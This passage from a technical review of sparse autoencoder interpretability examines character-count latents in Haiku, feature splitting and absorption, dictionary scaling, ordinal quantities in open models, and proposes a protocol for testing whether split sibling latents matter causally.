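Unlike the count, the final decision has a real threshold, because the next word either fits or doesn't. About 90 per cent of the way through the network, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If we treat these as the axes of a graph, the cases where the token is too long lie on one side of a diagonal line, so a single weighted sum of the two representations can separate them from the cases where it fits.

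The researchers fitted such a boundary to the averages and applied it to real text. Given one random case that required a line break and one that did not, it ranked the first higher 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors occur because Haiku does not always predict the next word correctly. The researchers think the full mechanism must be more complicated, partly to handle words of several tokens.

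Some latents in the dictionary are active only when the next token would be too long for the line, and they promote a line break. Others are active when the token would just fit, and they suppress a break. In the aluminum prompt, the most influential latent in the attribution graph is of the first kind. Its largest inputs come from a latent that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line. The split between latents that promote a break and latents that suppress one matches a distinction the network has to make, so the lesson from the count latents does not apply to every split in this circuit.

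### Two descriptions and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues regard the count latents and the curve as valid, dual descriptions of the same thing. Apart from reconstruction error, the activities of the ten latents describe the count completely, and the weights between latents describe what the boundary heads do. One can equally describe the count as a position on a curve and the heads as rotating that curve. They expect that geometric structures in other models will generally allow both kinds of description.

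They do think the two descriptions differ in simplicity. The latents break one quantity into many parts with many interactions, so an investigator who stops there understands the computation in a needlessly complicated way. They call this added complexity a "complexity tax". Finding the curve reduced it in this case, and they suggest that hierarchical representations or large-scale patterns in the weights might reduce it in others.

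They also stress how much the latents helped them. They had made little progress on the task with probes and interventions alone, because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they looked for a mixture of token position and line width, which Haiku does not represent cleanly, and they did not expect to find the width only at line breaks. The latents helped them find the right quantities, though the latents themselves looked like dozens of vague "newline" latents until the researchers tested them on text with known widths. The geometric description took them much more time, and such a description is hard to construct for a concept that nobody knows how to measure. They therefore regard any true and understandable description that a dictionary can find automatically as a considerable achievement.

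This position is reasonable, but the two descriptions are equivalent only as accounts of the activations and of what the heads compute from them. They suggest different numbers of features. Counting latents gives ten, while counting the quantities that the boundary heads compare gives two, the count and the width.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

If the borders belong to the dictionary, we might expect a larger dictionary to have more of them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how far this could go. In their model, a dictionary distributes its latents among features to reduce its total loss. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature that has n latents is proportional to n^−β. When β is smaller than α, the dictionary keeps adding latents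 to common manifolds instead of finding rarer features, and the number of features it finds grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the number of latents. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.05, which are within the range of the paper's speculative estimates, a dictionary ten times larger would find only about 4.5 times as many features. In a simulation with just one manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

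When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, the SAEs learned finer and finer tiles, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens. But when the feature's strength varied as well as its position, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. The researchers consider this second case more realistic, but they did not determine which applies to real networks.

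Gurnee and colleagues found evidence against runaway splitting, at least for character counts. They compared three dictionaries of different sizes and found count latents with very similar ranges in all of them, including the gradual widening at higher counts. They therefore say that the latents tile the curve "in a canonical way". They suggest that the start of the line fixes the first tile, since a count can't be lower than zero, and that the first tile determines the positions of the others.

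This is a stronger kind of regularity than the manifold account requires, and the number of tiles here does not depend on the dictionary size the investigator chose. However, this regularity doesn't show that the network uses the tiles' borders. All three dictionaries approximated the same curve, and if their training objectives were similar, that alone could explain why the cuts matched. A better test would be to vary the objective. Bhalla and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the shapes of the tiles depended on the type: TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty divided it with straight cuts. Bhalla and colleagues also argue that different training runs can produce different but equally valid tilings, which would be hard to reconcile with every manifold having a canonical set of tiles. The character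 count may be unusual in having a natural starting point.

The count latents do split in another way. Gurnee and colleagues describe three that are active over roughly the same interval, from about 20 to 45 characters:

| Latent | When it is active within this interval |
|---|---|
| LCC2.a | At all line widths |
| LCC2.b | Mainly when the lines are long |
| LCC2.c | Mainly when the end of the line is near |

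This case is closer to the splits in earlier sections because the latents share a count and differ in a second property. The appendix gives only their response curves and reports no ablation or swap, so there is no causal evidence about the differences between them.

The boundary heads could use these differences, since anything in the current token's activation can affect the query. But they don't obviously need to, because they get the width from the line break, and the same rotation works at every width. LCC2.c is an unlikely input to the comparison. It can respond to the approaching end of the line only if its activations already combine the count with the width, so it probably reflects the result of a comparison. To test whether the boundary heads use the split, an experimenter could replace LCC2.a with LCC2.b and measure how the heads' attention to each line break changes. If the attention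 stayed the same, the heads would not be using the split. Later layers might still use it, for instance because the width of a text's lines is evidence of what kind of document it is.

### Other ordinal quantities

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for similar curves in open models by repeating parts of the line-breaking study on several model families. Gemma-2-9B correctly predicted 78 per cent of line breaks and Qwen3-8B 63 per cent. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 20 per cent, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64 per cent, so size alone does not explain the ability. In the Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models that T-Tech analysed, the average activations lay on a curve, and three principal components captured at least 94 per cent of the variance. Public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B had latents that peaked at different points along the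 line.

T-Tech ran no interventions, and every line in its text had the same maximum width, 150 characters. The number of characters remaining was therefore always 150 minus the number so far, so a latent for "30 characters remaining" would look exactly like a latent for "120 characters so far". Only a dataset with several maximum widths can distinguish them.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied other quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. These included how deeply brackets are nested, how far a line of Python is indented, the row and column of a cell in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number. They calculated the average activation for each value and trained probes to read the value. They then replaced a token's components along the three main directions of the averages with those of a token that had a different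 value, and measured how often the probe still gave the original one:

| Quantity | Components needed for 90% of variance (all models) | Probe accuracy, Gemma-2-2B | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 50% | 15% |
| Table column | 1 | 92% | 18% |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 93% | 43% |
| Table row | 1–4 | 72% | 14% |

Replacing three random directions lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Order of magnitude needed four or five components and showed no clear progression from small to large. Many of the most variable SAE latents for order of magnitude had a pronounced peak, but none rose or fell steadily with the number's size.

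Attention heads also treated these quantities differently. In Qwen3-4B, some heads strongly changed the arrangement of the averages for indentation but kept their order, much as the boundary heads do with character counts. This effect was much weaker in the Gemma models. The study could not examine tiling in Qwen3-4B, where the effect was strongest, because there are no public SAEs for that model.

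Bassi and Tomar describe the replacement experiment as causal confirmation in their conference abstract, but in the paper they explain that it shows where information is concentrated, not whether the model's behaviour depends on it. Like two of the SAEBench tests, the experiment measures only the effect on a probe, so it is much weaker evidence than the substitution of character counts in Haiku, which changed the model's own prediction.

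The result for bracket depth also differs from the Haiku curve more than it first appears to. One component captures over 90 per cent of the variance for bracket depth, whereas the character count needed six to reach 95. Bassi and Tomar found that in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction and only depth 0 stood apart. The main component may therefore mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them. Some SAE latents nevertheless peak at particular depths, and the small differences between depths could still matter to the model. Showing that they do would require changing the represented depth and checking whether the model then closes a different number of brackets.

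## Comparing the effects of parent, child and sibling latents directly

We know when each of the three overlapping count latents in Haiku is active, but nobody has replaced one with another to see what changes. The same is true of most split latents. Some researchers have come closer by measuring how related latents affect the rest of a network, and others have examined how reliable such measurements are.

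### Searching for related latents by their effects

Chanin and colleagues could recognise absorption because they had a probe for each letter. Most concepts have no such probe, and nobody knows in advance which concepts a model represents. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* (2025), a blog post, describes an attempt to find absorption without labels by searching for pairs of latents that have similar effects when ablated but are never active on the same token. A parent and the child that has absorbed its direction should fit this description, because both write the parent's direction and training for sparsity keeps them from being active together.

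Their reasoning starts from a model like the one in Chanin and colleagues' proof, with perpendicular features A ("this token is 'short'") and B ("this word starts with S"). An SAE with full absorption can represent them as follows:

| Latent | Activation | Direction it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | ReLU(x·(A + B) − 1) | A + B |
| General | ReLU(x·(B − A)) | B |

On "short", the specific latent has an activation of 1 and the general latent 0. On "snake", the activations are reversed.

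Suppose a second SAE, trained on a later layer, has separate latents for A and B. Ablating the specific latent on "short" switches off both, while ablating the general latent on "snake" switches off only the latent for B. The researchers call the list of changes from each ablation an effect vector. Here the effect vectors are (−1, −1) and (0, −1), and their cosine similarity is about 0.71.

They tried the method on Gemma-2-2B with two SAEs from Gemma Scope, using about a million prompts to check which latents were active together. The strongest links between the two SAEs mostly joined latents with related meanings, so the measurements reflected real relationships. But the similarity of the effect vectors did not reliably identify absorption. A histogram of the similarities lacked the two peaks expected if absorbed pairs formed a distinct group, and pairs that looked like absorption appeared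 at both ends of the range.

They suggest several reasons for the failure. Latents for the tokens "Barack" and "Obama" would never be active on the same token and would have similar effects, although neither had absorbed the other. Other pairs might seem mutually exclusive only because the sample lacked a word that activates both. Latents for "starts with E" and for pachyderms, for example, could both be active on "elephant". Ordinary splitting also produces pairs that are never active together and have similar effects, such as latents for upper-case and lower-case S.

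Even if this search were reliable, it would show only that two latents share an effect, which we would expect of siblings anyway. The difference between their effects is what matters here, and the later SAE can distort it.

### When the later dictionary has split in the same way

The researchers point out that their method fails if the later SAE has the same absorption as the earlier one. In that case, the later SAE has one latent for "short" and another for all other S words. Ablating the earlier SAE's specific latent switches off only the first of these, and ablating its general latent switches off only the second. The effect vectors are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so their similarity is zero.

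We can extend their example with a coarser dictionary, which has a latent for B but none for A, and with a swap, in which the general latent replaces the specific one on "short":

| Latents in the later SAE | Ablate specific | Ablate general | Similarity | Swap on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "short"; "starts with S" | −1, −1 | 0, −1 | 0.71 | −1, 0 |
| "short"; "starts with S" except "short" | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | 0 | −1, +1 |
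| "starts with S" only | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The network and the earlier SAE are the same in every row, but the two latents look related, unrelated or identical depending on the dictionary used to measure their effects. The swap test does not solve this problem. With the dictionary in the second row, a swap seems to replace one later latent completely with another, even though any part of the network that reads only B receives the same input as before. With the coarse dictionary, a swap seems to do nothing, even if the network reads A.

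This also matters for attribution graphs, because their edges connect latents. If a transcoder splits a "Texas" feature in the same way at several layers, each narrow latent may appear to have its own pathway even though the network has only one.

The researchers suggest that the best second SAE might be one trained on the same layer with a different random seed. Such an SAE may differ from the first, since EleutherAI found that two TopK SAEs trained on the same data from different starting values shared only about 53 per cent of their latents, with less overlap between larger SAEs. However, the training objective would still favour absorbing common words in both SAEs, so a new seed doesn't guarantee a different split. An SAE on the same layer also can't help answer our question, because none of the network's computation takes place between the two dictionaries.

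It is safer to measure effects in the network itself. A neuron in the next MLP takes a weighted sum of the activation vector, using weights the network learned without any dictionary. If swapping one sibling latent for another changes these neurons' inputs more than random changes of the same size do, the next layer receives the difference between the siblings. Output logits are also independent of the dictionary and easier to interpret, but they cover only the next token on the prompts tested, and later layers may cancel an effect before it reaches them. An experimenter could use neurons to test whether the network responds to a difference, and logits to test whether the response fits the latents' labels.

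### Injecting a parent or a child direction

*HiPACE* measured the effects of parent and child directions on logits. Its model of a family of concepts resembles our example of two siblings with a shared part. Each child has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent's direction, the residual directions rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to each other, and α scales the residual directions. Several children can be active at once in this model, unlike most of the siblings we have considered.

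Suppose that k children are active and each active latent costs λ. A dictionary of children reconstructs the activation exactly at a cost of λk. A single parent latent costs λ but leaves out the residual parts, which adds an error of α²k. The parent is therefore cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and two active children, this threshold is 0.5. With only one active child, there is no threshold, because both options use one latent and only the parent leaves an error. So if siblings are never active together and the dictionary has room for both, keeping them merged has no advantage under this loss.

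The study then used Pythia-160m, a small open model, and families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. A family might be fruit, with the children apple, banana and pear. The researchers' preregistered measure failed, giving a correlation of +0.41 where the theory predicted −0.6 or lower. They then developed another measure from the SAE's decoder directions, which gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers on families they had not used to develop it. These correlations describe how the SAE represents families and don't show what the model does with them.

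To test causality, the researchers added directions to the residual stream at layer 6 and measured the logit of the correct parent category relative to alternatives. Adding the parent direction raised this margin by a median of 0.0523, and adding a child direction raised it by the same amount. Reversing the sign of the parent direction lowered it by 0.0474, while random directions changed it by less than 0.001. They concluded that the effect comes from the subspace the family shares, not from a unique parent direction.

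The results fit that conclusion, but the measured outcome could not have shown whether the model uses the child directions separately. An apple and a banana are both fruit, so even a model that distinguishes them perfectly should favour "fruit" equally for both, much as in the spelling task. An outcome on which the children should differ, such as the logits of "red" and "yellow" in a question about colour, could have shown whether the model uses the residual parts.

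The exact match between parent and child is also a little surprising. If both directions had length one and α were 0.5, a child would contain only 0.89 of a unit of v, so we would expect a shift of about 0.047. The residual parts may have been very small, or the child directions may have been scaled to contain as much of v as the parent. The medians may also have matched while individual families differed, and the researchers say they still need confidence intervals at the family level.

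They propose orthogonalised interventions as the next step. For a child direction u and a parent direction v of length one, this means separating

u = (u·v)v + r

and adding each part on its own. If the model uses both, the part along v should raise "fruit" for every child, while the residual part r of "apple" should affect questions about apples and leave "fruit" roughly where it was. But adding the residual part of "apple" to a text with no fruit in it could create an activation that the model never normally produces. It would be better to keep v in place and exchange the residual part of "apple" for that of "banana", which is a sibling swap with the shared part held fixed.

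These experiments also add directions instead of removing those already present. When the researchers ablated the parent direction, the margin fell by only 0.0086, about a sixth of the rise from adding it. They therefore claim only that the family directions are sufficient to shift the logits, not that the model needs them on ordinary prompts.

### How much one latent's effects vary between contexts

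Siblings are usually active in different texts, so a comparison of their average effects also compares those texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how serious this problem is for individual latents by ablating each one in up to 64 contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the logits. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and three SAEs (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka), each with about 65,000 latents.

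They scaled each vector of logit changes to length one to separate the direction of an effect from its size, then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts. A score near 1 means removing the latent always moves the logits in about the same direction. They call this pattern a directed ray.

Some of the latents came from the RAVEL task of changing the country associated with a city. Of the 10,632 latents that were active in enough contexts, only 25 had effects that formed a directed ray. Between 14 and 36 per cent, depending on the SAE, had effects with some low-dimensional structure. The method could not identify any structure in the effects of most of the rest.

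Consistency was also rare among latents for tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Only 3 of 239 cases formed a directed ray, although the latents clearly mattered. Ablating nine TopK latents reduced accuracy on one task from 100 to 18 per cent, while ablating nine comparable random latents left it at about 94 per cent. A latent that helps the model copy a word should raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the logits can change while its function stays the same.

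These counts depend on the thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose, and many latents fell into none of their categories. They also studied only one layer of one model. But a latent's effects vary enough between contexts that the average similarity between two siblings' effects can be misleading on its own. For example, if each sibling's effects are only 0.20 similar to its own effects in other contexts, an average similarity of 0.18 between the siblings is close to the highest value we could expect, so it doesn't show that they have little in common.

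We can correct for this in a simple case. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two siblings' average effects after scaling each individual effect to length one. If the variation between contexts is independent, then the average similarity within a sibling is |m₁|² or |m₂|², and the average similarity between siblings is m₁·m₂. The similarity of the underlying average directions is therefore

m₁·m₂ / (|m₁||m₂|)

which in the example is 0.18/0.20, or 0.9. The correction removes the random variation between contexts but not a systematic difference between the two siblings' contexts. If one latent is active in recipes and the other in contracts, their average effects may differ because the two kinds of text have different likely continuations. Only a comparison of both latents on the same prompt avoids that problem.

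### Why activations do not predict the effect of a swap

These interventions are needed because what siblings do generally can't be inferred from when they are active, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a standard importance score ranked as most strongly associated with the task hardly changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd, which altered the activations only about a quarter as much, raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their main results, so it is only an illustration.

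Ordinary prompts only show how a network responds to combinations of activations that occur in the data. Let F be the function from activations to an output. We can add a term to F that is zero on every activation in the data but changes in some direction in which the data never vary. The new function fits the observations equally well, but an intervention in that direction can have any effect, depending on the term we add. We therefore can't determine the effect of the intervention from activations and outputs alone, however many prompts we collect.

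Sibling swaps are especially prone to this problem because they change one latent and leave the rest of the context unchanged, and the resulting combination may never occur naturally.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, the activation is always (X, X) and the network uses only the second number. A regression on the first number predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but changing the first number alone has no effect. If the first number is the difference between two siblings and the second is the rest of the context, the siblings will appear to predict the vocabulary of contracts and recipes even though the network gets this information from the rest of the context. Guo and colleagues note that splitting and absorption can create such dependencies by spreading a concept over several latents.

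They tested how much this matters in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They predicted an intervention's effect first from a linear regression of the output on the latent's direction, and then from the intervention's attribution. They calculated the attribution from the output's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. Across the four models, the median attribution was only 2.8 to 4.6 per cent as large as the regression slope, and the effects of small interventions closely matched the attribution.

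For ablations that had an effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, while the regression did so in 17 to 35 per cent. The regression scored low partly because it used only the last token's activations and because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the regression predicted almost no effect for about a third of the selected latents that had an appreciable attribution, nearly always because those latents were never active on the last token. A better regression would make fewer of these errors but could not remove the underlying problem.

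The results for gradients suggest an inexpensive way to choose which siblings to test. For a swap from u₁ to u₂ at strength h, the predicted effect is

h(u₂ − u₁)·∇F

where ∇F is the gradient of the output. One backward pass through the network gives this prediction for every pair of siblings at that layer. If the siblings' directions have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the swap changes the activation by only 0.63 times as much as an ablation does, which should make the approximation more accurate. But it remains an approximation. Guo and colleagues found that gradients usually gave the right sign for changes as large as a latent's maximum activation, but at five times that size most predictions were off by more than half of the actual effect. They also can't show whether a swap takes a neuron past its threshold.

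### Separate directions with overlapping effects

Even if two latents act on the network separately, each may affect more than the concept it is labelled with. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences from a grammar, which let them control four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They analysed Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with several kinds of SAE.

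Most latents tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Probes that predicted a concept kept improving until they used at least ten latents. By the usual correlational measures, then, the SAEs separated the concepts well but also split them.

The researchers next steered the model by setting the most influential latent for each concept to five times its maximum activation. They used probes on the final layer to measure how much each concept changed. When they steered two latents for different concepts together, the result was nearly the sum of the separate effects, with R² between 0.93 and 1.00. They call such latents disjoint because they take them to act on separate parts of the activation space.

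Yet the latents were not selective. Mueller and colleagues divided a latent's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on the others. The mean score was 0.33 or less in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, SAE type and training data they reported. A score of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, though each side effect may be smaller than the intended one. Some individual latents scored much higher.

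They again measured the outcome with probes rather than the model's own predictions. The steering was also much stronger than the latents' normal effects, so side effects might be smaller at ordinary strengths. They chose one latent per concept and did not compare the ten or more latents into which a concept had split. Still, the result suggests that an experimenter who finds that swapping siblings changes the expected output should also check whether the swap changes outputs on which the siblings ought to agree.

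### A protocol for comparing siblings

These results suggest how to design a more decisive experiment. Suppose that a small SAE has a latent for full stops, and that a larger SAE splits it into one latent for contracts and another for recipes. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Use one set of texts to label the latents, and choose the outcomes before testing on another set. The siblings should agree on the total probability of words with a capital letter. They should differ on the logit of "Landlord" minus that of "Stir".
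2. Write pairs of prompts that are as similar as possible, such as "Return the deposit to the tenant." and "Return the pan to the heat." Measure each latent's usual activation at the full stop.
3. On the contract prompt, ablate the contract latent, replace it with the recipe latent, and replace it with the parent. Leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place each time.
4. Add random changes of the same size as the swap. Also replace the whole activation vector at the full stop with the one from the recipe prompt, to see how much any change at that position could achieve.
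5. Record the inputs to the next layer's neurons and attention heads as well as the logits. Repeat the experiment in the other direction and on many pairs of prompts.

The strengths in the third step need care because a swap can accidentally change the shared part. Let v be the parent's direction, and suppose the contract latent has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with v and the recipe latent 0.6. If the contract latent's activation is 3, it writes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 units of v. To write the same amount, the recipe latent needs an activation of 2.4/0.6 = 4, and the parent needs 2.4. If 4 is outside the recipe latent's usual range, the experimenter should use a different prompt.

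The random changes should also leave the component along v unchanged. One way to produce them is to take differences between activations at full stops in unrelated documents, remove any component along v, and scale the results to the length of the swap. The changes will then vary in roughly the same directions as real activations.

The possible results have different meanings:

| "Landlord" minus "Stir" after the swap | Capital letters after the swap | Interpretation |
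|---|---|---|
| Falls by more than under random changes | Unchanged | The network uses the distinction on these prompts |
| Changes no more than under random changes | Unchanged, but ablation lowers them | The shared part matters; there is no sign that the distinction does |
| Falls by more than under random changes | Also change | The siblings differ in something besides their labels |
| Unchanged, even when the whole activation is replaced | Unchanged | These prompts can't test the distinction at this position |

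The first result would reach grade 3. To reach grade 4, the experimenter would look for neurons or attention heads whose inputs change with the swap and check whether undoing those changes restores the original logits. Making the same change at other tokens, such as commas, would test whether the network merely adds a general "recipe" feature to a general "full stop" feature.

To estimate how often splitting follows distinctions that a network uses, researchers would have to apply the protocol to a random sample of sibling pairs. Gradients could help them find pairs with large effects, but a sample chosen that way would make useful splits look more common than they are. They would also need to repeat the estimate with dictionaries trained with other seeds and objectives, because another dictionary may split the same parent differently.
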